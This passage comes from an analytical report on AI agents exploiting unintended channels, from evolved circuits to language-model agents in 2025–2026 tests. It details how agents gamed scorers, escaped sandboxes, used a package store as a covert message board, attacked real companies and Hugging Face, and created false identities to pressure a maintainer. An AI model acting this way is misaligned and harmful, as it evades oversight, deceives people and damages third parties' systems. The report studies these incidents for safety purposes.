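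He then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced the wires back from the output and found that about half of the cells had no path to it. Next, a program fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value and kept the change whenever performance did not suffer. This left 32 cells that mattered, including some with no path to the output. Fixing one of these severely degraded the circuit, although none of its neighbours used its output.

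Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. A cell draws a little extra current when it switches, which lowers the voltage available to the cells around it. A changing voltage on one wire also disturbs the charge on a wire beside it. Chip designers keep these effects too small to turn a 0 into a 1, but a circuit that isn't restricted to 0s and 1s can respond to them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports electromagnetic coupling as the explanation, but Thompson did not establish which of the two mechanisms was responsible. Security researchers later used electrical disturbance between neighbouring memory cells in an attack called Rowhammer.

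An ordinary logic simulator could not have produced this result. It computes each cell's output from the inputs wired to it, so a cell with no path to the circuit's output has no effect in the simulation. To include the missing effects, a simulator would need equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon. According to Thompson, such equations are impractical to work with, so designers restrict circuits to behaviour they can analyse.

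Thompson's circuit did what he asked, and he had lifted the usual restrictions so that the search could use the physics of the silicon, so the circuit was not a failure of his design. His mistake came afterward, when his diagram of everything that could affect the output left out cells that did affect it. He had an advantage over the other designers in this section because he expected something strange.

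The original experiment does not establish the common claim that the circuit worked only on the chip where it evolved. *The Descent Of The Man-Made*, from Christ's College, Cambridge, for example, describes a 37-component circuit that failed on another chip. The 1997 paper describes 32 cells and a milder test, in which Thompson moved the final population to a different region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7 percent of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and after 100 more generations performance was perfect again. Thompson expected trouble on other chips and proposed testing every candidate on about ten of them at different temperatures, so the stronger claim may rest on later work.

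The circuit was sensitive to its surroundings, but somewhat less than its reputation suggests. The chip's temperature varied by about 5 °C either way during evolution, and the finished circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Outside that range, with a light bulb beside the chip or the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the output flickered for one of the tones.

### The evolved radio

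A few years later, Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal by itself. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe the apparatus, a board with ten transistors and a grid of electronic switches that a computer could set to connect them in different ways. The target was 25,000 cycles per second, without the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the timing. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so Layzell also gave credit for any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. For frequencies above 60 cycles per second, the score was

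a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency over 20 measurements taken over 2 milliseconds, and k is a constant. The fraction f_min / f_max, the lowest measured frequency divided by the highest, rewards a steady signal. Layzell anticipated one kind of outside interference, the 50 Hz hum of the British mains. To avoid rewarding a circuit for picking it up, he made the score just a for frequencies below 60 Hz.

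Ten of 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, which stayed steady enough for 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. The search had connected them to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so very faint signals could drive the circuit. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage also rose when someone brought a hand near.

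Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not in practice have led to such a device, because the experimenter has to specify in advance how the surroundings can affect a circuit. To find the radio in simulation, Layzell would have had to include the radio emissions of the office computers, which he would have done only if he already suspected they mattered. An earlier result supports this explanation. One of his circuits stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope measuring it, because current had been flowing to ground through the instrument. Once he knew this, he added the oscilloscope to a simulation as a resistor, and the simulated circuit worked. The working oscillators were harder to simulate. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected in the real circuit did not oscillate.

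Several of Layzell's circuits depended so much on their surroundings that they were nearly useless elsewhere. Replacing the transistors of a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30 percent. Some oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They worked again when Layzell reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but not if the computer set the switches in a different order.

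The radio is good evidence that a physical system can have channels its owner has not listed, even when he has thought about interference. It is weaker evidence about what software could do, because the search could rearrange transistors and switches, which a program on an ordinary computer cannot do. The circuits also did nothing with the signals except amplify them, and this improved their scores only because Layzell rewarded strong output.

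### What the cases have in common

Nobody was defending these environments. Sims and Cheney wanted plausible motion in a reasonable amount of computing time, and had no reason to expect that bodies would evolve to exploit their rounding errors. The hiders and the tic-tac-toe programs did have opponents, but the hiders could respond only within the game, by locking objects, and the students' programs could not repair themselves during a match. When an attempt failed, the next one started afresh, and even the hide-and-seek agents that strayed out of bounds lost only 10 points.

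The optimizers also worked directly on the real environment, or on the simulator that contained the flaw, and received a score for every attempt. This is a large part of why repeated search finds such bugs. The score usually rewarded partial success too, which Thompson and Layzell both had to arrange deliberately before their searches made progress. How often similar searches found nothing is unknown, because *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* chose its stories from 90 submissions for their interest.

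None of these agents recognized that it was using a bug. The seekers learned to surf on boxes by the same process that had taught them to climb ramps, and nothing in their observations or rewards marked surfing as a mistake and climbing as legitimate. The agents' skills also didn't always transfer to other tasks. Baker and colleagues gave their trained agents five new tasks in the same simulator, with the same kinds of objects, and the agents did somewhat better than untrained ones on most of them. But they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents that started from nothing, even though hiders had built shelters in hundreds of millions of earlier games.

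## Language-model agents in misconfigured test infrastructure

The agents in simulators and games could not read instructions, so they could not have knowingly disobeyed one. A language-model agent gets its task in words and often writes out its reasoning. It also runs on ordinary computers, where an unmodeled channel can lead to somebody's server. Two facts about each case matter for the argument about hacking. The first is whether the agent used access that someone had left open by mistake or found a previously unknown software flaw, which is usually harder and much closer to what people fear from a superhuman attacker. The second is whether an agent that attacked a real machine knew it had left the test or thought the machine was part of the exercise.

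### A target that failed to start

OpenAI (2024) described an early case in its safety report on the o1 models, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer. In a capture-the-flag challenge, o1-preview was supposed to obtain the flag by exploiting a vulnerability in a program that ran in a separate container, an isolated environment on a host machine. A bug in the evaluation infrastructure kept the container from starting. When the model couldn't connect, it scanned the local network for a possible fault and found a management interface that a misconfiguration had left open. This interface could start and inspect containers on the host machine. The model used it to locate the broken container and briefly tried to repair it. When that failed, the model started a modified copy of the container that disclosed the flag.

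OpenAI calls this behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from the model. Its evaluation infrastructure did not rely on the barrier the model had crossed, and the intended isolation held. But in the same passage, OpenAI also sees key elements of power seeking and of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue the same useful means, such as money or access. When the model could not reach its goal in the normal way, it gained access to the host machine and used that access to reach the goal.

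The two readings are compatible, since one is about the harm done and the other about the pattern of behaviour. But "power seeking" suggests more than the case supports. The model gained access to one machine, for one task, after the intended route had failed. A human administrator whose server would not start might have looked for the same interface. OpenAI also doesn't mention any instruction against using the interface, so the case doesn't show whether a rule would have stopped the model.

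The management interface had also been left open, and the model needed little hacking skill to find it. A version of o1-preview with about the same ability, given twelve attempts at each challenge, solved 43 percent of those at high-school level, none at university level and 7.3 percent at professional level. OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk as low. According to a footnote, most of the solutions the o1 models found were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. For example, the organisers had designed one challenge to require an advanced programming technique, but a model solved it with a simple one. Published solution guides show only the advanced technique, so human contestants may have missed the simple one too. These shortcuts are better evidence than the management interface that a weak model can find what experts overlook, although the experts were designing a puzzle rather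 than protecting a system.

### Gamed tests in 2025

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems for catastrophic risks, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7 percent of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster but changed the timer instead. METR thought the rates differed so much because the research tasks let the agent see the code that scored it.

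Palisade Research, another nonprofit, instructed language models to win against a strong chess program and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. Some models edited the file that stored the position to give themselves a winning position. They did not have to bypass any protection to do this, because they could already write to the file. According to press coverage in February 2025, o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 percent of its games and succeeded in 6 percent, while a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek tried in 11 percent and never succeeded.

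A system built by the Japanese company Sakana AI is a closer example of an agent exploiting a flaw nobody knew of. In February 2025 Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster programs for graphics chips. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but outside users soon found that some of the programs were no faster. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let programs avoid the check for correct answers. Sakana had published the results as genuine, so it evidently had not known about the flaw. However, the flaw was in the company's own scoring code, and outsiders found fault with that code within days.

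Popular tests have had similar gaps. NIST reports that users of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix bugs in real programs, found agents looking up later versions of the code in the project's history. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the AI developer Anthropic examined the link between faulty tasks and cheating by building impossible versions of common tests. Some leading models cheated on them in most cases.

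### Exploits that training rewarded

The o1-preview incident happened in an evaluation, and the score may have had no further effect on the model. In training, an exploit that earns a reward becomes more likely to recur. OpenAI found two such cases when it reviewed the training of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack.

In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program. It could send inputs to the hidden program and compare the outputs with its own. The agent exploited a vulnerability that let it write files into the environment where the original was stored. That gave it access to the program, which it copied into its submission. In the other case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a social media site running on a local machine. The site's interface couldn't set the time. While exploring its environment, the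 agent discovered that its web browser was running with administrator rights. It used those rights to give itself full control of the machine, then changed the time.

Both agents received a positive reward. The browser had excessive rights because of a misconfiguration, so the agent using it had no barrier to get past. The library case involved an actual vulnerability that OpenAI seems not to have known about beforehand, so it is one of the few cases here in which an agent discovered a flaw and got past an intended barrier. OpenAI does not say how hard the flaw was to find, and code that connects an agent to a single training task has probably had much less scrutiny than a commercial product with many users.

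The timestamp task also shows why broken tasks are especially risky in training. If a task has no intended solution, any attempt that earns a reward must have used an unintended one, so training on that task can reinforce only exploits. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks but says the scale of its training makes it difficult to catch them all. It reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that cheating, particularly probing of the infrastructure, became more common as training went on. The two cases are unusually elaborate, as the vast majority of the cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in version histories. OpenAI adds that developers sometimes want an agent to find a hidden shortcut, so it is hard to decide which shortcuts to penalize.

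### An impossible task at the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests new models before and after their release. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a capture-the-flag test that was impossible to solve because staff had misconfigured it. The model being tested wrote code and ran it on an external service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure from outside. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage and leaked nothing. AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

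As in the o1-preview case, the test was broken and the agent turned to the infrastructure around it. The main difference was that AISI's infrastructure kept the agent out. The case is therefore slight evidence that ordinary defences work, and it shows the agent's persistence more than its ability. The agent is very unlikely to have mistaken the evaluation infrastructure for the fictional target, although it may have considered attacking it permissible.

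AISI then measured how often models attempt something of the kind. It counts as cheating any action outside a task's scope or against its rules, taken to reach the goal by a route the task was not meant to permit. Another language model searched the records of the tests for such actions. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the results for 475 runs with each model:

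| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats the figures as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed cases. It saw no clear relation between a model's ability and its rate of cheating. The rates count very different acts together. Some models searched the web for solutions or probed the scoring software, and others attacked a system that was not the target, so a rate of 10 percent does not mean that a model tried to break out of one test in ten.

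### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

Irregular, a firm that tests the hacking ability of AI models for their developers, ran capture-the-flag challenges that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a misconfiguration left them connected. Anthropic discovered this in July 2026, when it searched its own records for similar incidents after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model broke into real systems, affecting three organizations in total.

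Four of the six runs were attempts at the same challenge, whose target was a fictional company with a name that happened to match a real company's domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked it. It obtained passwords and other credentials, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data.

In another challenge, the fictional company's instructions for new developers included installing a software package that did not exist. Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious package and published it under the missing package's name in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely downloads new packages to check them for malware. The model collected that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.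 In the remaining run, an unreleased research model could not reach its target. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic says that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login, and did not find or exploit any complex vulnerabilities. The path to the internet was open, and using it took no ingenuity. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about it, so it was an unmodeled channel by this report's definition. These cases are better evidence of gaps in the testers' knowledge of their own infrastructure than of the agents' hacking skill.

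They also show that basic techniques work against some real organizations. Anthropic had contacted two of the victims by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate does not measure how readily the models attack real companies. Anthropic does not report how many runs had an open connection, or in how many of those a model came across a real system that resembled its target.

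OpenAI (2026) reports a similar accident involving its models. A fictional target in one of Irregular's tests had the same name as a real domain. The model exploited what appeared to be a basic vulnerability in the real website, then found and used credentials for the site. OpenAI rules out both a zero-day and a sophisticated sandbox escape.

Soon afterwards, Meta said that an error by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model had hacked another company (Reuters, 2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source as saying that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the victim's internal systems. Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) quotes a CNN report in which a Meta spokesperson said the model had exploited a vulnerability in a similar way to the earlier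 cases. The spokesperson's statement suggests, but does not establish, that the vulnerability was again a basic flaw.

Several developers reported the same kind of accident within a week, but many of these accidents could stem from one misconfiguration, so the reports may not be independent confirmations. Irregular told OpenAI that related incidents at other developers had come from the same testing environment, and the coincidence of names in OpenAI's account matches the one in Anthropic's so closely that both may describe the same challenge. The accidents do show that models from different developers behave alike when they have an open connection and a target they cannot find.

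The agents may have been capable of harder attacks than the basic techniques they relied on. An agent that can get in with a weak password has no reason to look for an unknown flaw. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered several zero-day vulnerabilities in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices, while attempting one of the firm's benchmarks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also used previously unknown flaws.

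### Tests with internet access on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July 2026, in which seven models tried to break into simulated company networks. AISI had deliberately connected the test to the internet so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

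Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions outside the test, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). Most of the actions belonged to one long line of activity by a single agent, so they were not independent.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files and messages to real people, and planted instructions where it expected other companies' AI coding assistants to read them. An agent left public notes offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had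 left exposed.

AISI stresses that no agent escaped from its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. AISI had opened the connection on purpose. Anyone there could have said what would happen if an agent wrote to a software maintainer, so the channel was not unmodeled, but they had not expected an agent to do it. The case resembles the boat race in that each step was ordinary and only the overall course of action was a surprise. Unlike the boat, however, the agent encountered people who could refuse its requests, and its most serious attempts failed. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

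A faulty task is again part of the explanation. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* specifies that the error marked the intended way in as forbidden. The instructions also did not cover what agents were allowed to do on the internet. But AISI says these faults do not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way even when they had all the instructions they needed for the intended solution.

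AISI's part in the summer's incidents is hard to reconcile with some commentators' suspicion, mentioned by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that the incidents were a publicity stunt to make the developers' models look powerful. AISI does not sell models, and in its report it blames its own monitoring and test design for part of what happened.

### Whether the agents knew they had left the test

A weak password lets an attacker in regardless of what the attacker believes, so an agent's beliefs reveal little about its skill. Those beliefs matter for predicting whether instructions or safety training would restrain a capable agent. Evidence about them comes mostly from the reasoning that models write as they work, and it is incomplete. AISI found that models often cheated without writing any reasoning about the cheating. When AISI asked them afterwards, the models described what they had done as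 wrong less than half the time.

In the Irregular tests, the instructions were misleading. Anthropic's prompt described the environment to Claude as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to search for the flag. OpenAI's models were also falsely told that they had no internet access, and OpenAI says that its model mistook the real website for part of the simulation. A realistic company website is not enough to show that such a prompt is false, because the designers of these tests try to make their targets look real.

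But the three models in Anthropic's cases behaved differently once signs accumulated that the systems were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in its reasoning that the system was real but continued anyway. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet was real, and called this "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognize the genuine certificate authorities that vouched for its connections. The machines also gave the year as 2026, which presumably looked wrong because its training text came from earlier years. To publish the package, it needed an account, which required an email address, and it even tried to raise money for a phone number to get that address. It never reconsidered its conclusion,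 even when strangers' computers began to install the package. Anthropic thinks a person would probably have realized by then that this was no longer just a test.

The unreleased research model initially treated every machine it reached as simulated. It later found that the machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the challenge, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

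Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, though it has an interest in that conclusion because it trained the models. The conclusion fits the research model reasonably well. It fits Mythos 5 less well, because that model recognized what was at stake and then dismissed it on poor evidence. It fits Opus 4.7 worst, because that model recognized a real system in all four of its runs and continued. Anthropic says the model continued because it assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but the detailed account of the incident mentions this reasoning in only two of the runs. The most recent of the three models behaved best, which Anthropic finds mildly encouraging, but that model had only one run and stopped only after it had broken in.

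AISI's case is harder to judge because its agents had internet access as part of the test. Chaos Labs describes a run of more than 30 hours in which Mythos 5 attacked strangers. After failing to find a way into the simulated network, it searched a public code-sharing site for names from the fictional scenario. It found a project whose name contained a keyword from the test, and activity around that project led it to a second developer, whose email address shared a term with the simulated network's records. It concluded from these coincidences that both developers were part of the exercise.

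This looks like an honest mistake. But when someone publicly challenged its proposed code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. That might be evidence that it knew it was deceiving real people, but an agent playing an attacker in what it thought was a realistic exercise could have done the same. AISI calls the picture mixed and says it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

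## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's live systems. The agents in the Irregular tests had mostly needed only weak passwords and open services, but OpenAI's agents also used previously unknown software flaws, and Hugging Face was trying to keep intruders out. Of the known cases of agents exploiting a test, this one is the closest to real hacking.

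### The test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that university researchers designed with advice from AI developers. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks, each based on a real vulnerability. Ordinary programs account for 520 of them, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript for 185, and the core of the Linux operating system for 193. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to turn these into an exploit that runs unauthorized code. It proves success by retrieving a flag, as in capture-the-flag hacking contests, and can reset the target and try again.

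Even when the flag is right, a second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and rejects it if the first agent used a different flaw or copied a published exploit. In results from May 2026, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 tasks within two hours each, and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Wang and colleagues had switched off standard defences for these runs, and success fell substantially when they switched them on.

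OpenAI ran the test on its own machines to measure the limits of its models' abilities. It therefore turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The research model did most of the hacking. In later experiments, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that the instructions and tooling of its commercial products could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, though this result does not concern their ability to do so.

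The designers included some unsolvable tasks by mistake, because not every vulnerability can be exploited and it is often hard to tell which ones can. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, although some of these may only be very hard. When agents later began to discuss their tasks with each other, 93 percent of the tasks that came up were among these 198. An agent discussion was therefore about 47 times as likely to involve a given unsolved task as a given solved one. As in the broken tests at OpenAI and AISI, agents turned to the surrounding infrastructure when the intended route failed.

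The agents had no direct access to the internet, so they got the software packages they needed from a package store inside OpenAI's network. The store ran on Artifactory, a commercial product from JFrog, and could fetch things from outside the network that the agents could not reach themselves. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, sums up the result as a permitted dependency that became a route to the internet.

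### From a note in May to control of the package store

The events leading to the intrusion began in training runs unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive documents that it could not access. It tried and failed to make the package store fetch them, but accidentally left a file in the store. Four days later, another agent was missing a file of protein data. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. They did this without exploiting a vulnerability, because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

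By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. At about the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access, but the activity continued. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw in how the store renewed logins to give themselves administrator rights.

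A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and recognized that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to get into the network, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents kept control of the store until 4 July, when their traffic made it unavailable. OpenAI then discovered the unauthorized administrator account, took the store offline, rebuilt it without the shared login, and told JFrog about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had taken over the store.

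Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. Later that day they had a new message board that used directory names as messages. An agent needed only the permissions for installing packages to post on it, so removing the shared login had not stopped agents from exchanging messages.

### The break-in

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the machines that hosted their sandboxes. One of them then tried to connect to the internet, and when OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, it got around them through the package store. Outside OpenAI's network, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login, and used it as a base for the attack.

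The next day, an agent found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets users upload. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded one that exploited a flaw in this processing, and the server returned some of its secrets. About eleven hours later, an agent used a different flaw to run its own code on the server. From there, agents collected more credentials and moved on to other machines. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to holding administrative access across several of Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of machines managed as one.

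Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, describes an attack by an autonomous AI system but does not identify the model. OpenAI found the connection only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own systems. Agents had also taken control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud on 19 July and read 956 stored secrets, but this played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

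### Scale

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board around the time the attack started soon took part.

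According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging system.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, the company's timeline of 27 July, reconstructs 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters of related activity. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals:

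| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering the clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and cleaning up |

The total number of actions overstates the attack on Hugging Face itself. Agents did not enter its production systems until 11 July, so at least 4,914 of the actions, more than a quarter, took place elsewhere. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions failed. The companies' records also differ on when the agents first ran a command with full control of an outside machine. Hugging Face puts it at 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI's first confirmed case is at 11:34, so at least one of the records is probably incomplete.

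OpenAI calls the intrusion the most severe of the cases it has found. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that by 25 September the company had notified dozens of outside organizations about its models' behaviour. By early October the number had passed 100, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*, and OpenAI was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for more cases. The notifications don't all concern break-ins, because the review covers models that cluttered public wiki pages with messages to each other as well as models that bypassed access controls or used exposed credentials.

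### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI explained the intrusion as an attempt by the agents to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Its first public account, quoted by Kumari in *Decoded*, described the models as "hyperfocused" on other ways to obtain the answers. Hugging Face similarly concluded that the agent had inferred the company might host the test's reference solutions, and that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

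Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a way to generate the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read in the ExploitGym paper that a second agent checks how a contestant got the flag, and they expected this check to disqualify them. They hoped that records on Hugging Face of other ExploitGym runs would show how the check worked. OpenAI had left the check out of its version of the test, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags, without attacking anyone.

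The second explanation has better evidence. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only what the agents did to its systems. Many agents were also already confident that their tasks were impossible, which would leave no solution to steal. The agents did download private files from CyberGym, a related benchmark, but either explanation could account for this. But Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which they say were often unreliable, and some of the 700 agents may well have been looking for solutions.

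The disagreement makes no difference to judging the agents' skill, but it matters more for predicting whom such agents might attack. On OpenAI's account, the organizations at risk are those that might hold the answers to a test, while the other account also includes any that might know how the test is scored.

The agents apparently knew they had left the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, they realized the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought the shared effort to beat the scorer would be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents. Mythos 5, by contrast, had persuaded itself that its victims were simulated.

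### What let the agents through

The message board is a clear example of an unmodeled channel. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. If asked in April, an engineer would presumably have said that one agent would notice nothing after another had written to the package store.

By 27 June, the staff on call knew about the board, but OpenAI says that its existence and significance were still not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Knowledge of a large company's systems is spread across its staff, so some employees can know about a channel that the people who decide what to do about it have not taken into account.

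The idea also had a precedent in the July agents' training. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier board and the route to the internet were open. Its review of that training found that agents sometimes improvised ways to communicate, and that training reinforced this. The July board let hundreds of agents use what one of them had found, though it did not by itself get any of them into Hugging Face.

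The agents had to exploit actual vulnerabilities to get out of OpenAI's network and into Hugging Face's. The package store had flaws that let agents turn a forged credential into a valid one, make the store send requests on their behalf, substitute one stored item for another, and run code hidden in an uploaded package. At Hugging Face, flaws in the software that processed datasets let them read private files and run code hidden in a dataset's settings. All these flaws were zero-days, but each was of a type that security specialists had known about for years.

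Outside observers recognized the overall method too. The security vendor Elastic calls the attack path familiar, and the programmer Willison describes a classic attack pattern. OpenAI concedes that such groups of agents do not fundamentally change how intrusions work. In the most inventive step it reports, the agents combined ordinary public web services to bring stolen information back as a picture, but smuggling data through permitted services is an old technique.

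The vulnerabilities in Artifactory, the package store, are still the best evidence that trained agents can find flaws that defenders have missed. JFrog sells and maintains Artifactory for other companies, whereas the scoring code that Sakana's system exploited was an in-house program. Artifactory's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities (Willison, 2026), though it is unclear how many the agents used in the attack.

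Other parts of the attack did not require finding an unknown flaw. Somebody had published the 14 users' credentials in an open dataset. Agents found a login for another company's storage service in a public archive of pasted text. The application on Modal did not require a login. Hugging Face's processing machines, which opened files from strangers, held credentials that gave access deep into its network. These are ordinary lapses that a patient human intruder could also have exploited.

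OpenAI staff saw signs of the problem in May and again on 27 June, but the tests continued. The company says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the June alert also reached people who could have responded, and they let the run continue. If they had stopped it and closed the store to agents, the July attack would probably not have happened in this form.

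### What held

Several barriers worked, at least for a time. The 8 May attempt to reach Google Drive failed. After OpenAI rebuilt the package store, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, as did later attempts on 9 July to regain administrator rights. The network controls blocked a direct connection even from an agent that fully controlled its host machine, and that agent got out only because it could go through the package store instead.

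Inside Hugging Face, one GPT-5.6 agent obtained a working credential for a single machine. It tried to list the wider cluster and read its secrets, but the system denied both requests. An agent also changed a private code repository and proposed that Hugging Face adopt the change, but the proposal was closed and the change never reached the live service.

Modal's isolation also held. Agents had full control inside one customer's container, but Modal says that neither its platform nor the isolation between customers was compromised. OpenAI does not say whether any agent tried to break out of the container. The agents were looking for a machine with an internet connection and already had one, so Modal's isolation may never have been seriously tested.

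The limited damage is also weak evidence that the defences worked. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets or the software it distributes. But Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's timeline, told Fortune that the agent issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. The incident therefore does not show whether the defences would have stopped real destructive commands.

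It is also unclear how much Hugging Face contributed to ending the attack. Activity had already dropped sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why.

### Were these hardened production environments?

OpenAI concludes that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". The systems were in production, since they served real users, but only some parts of them were hardened.

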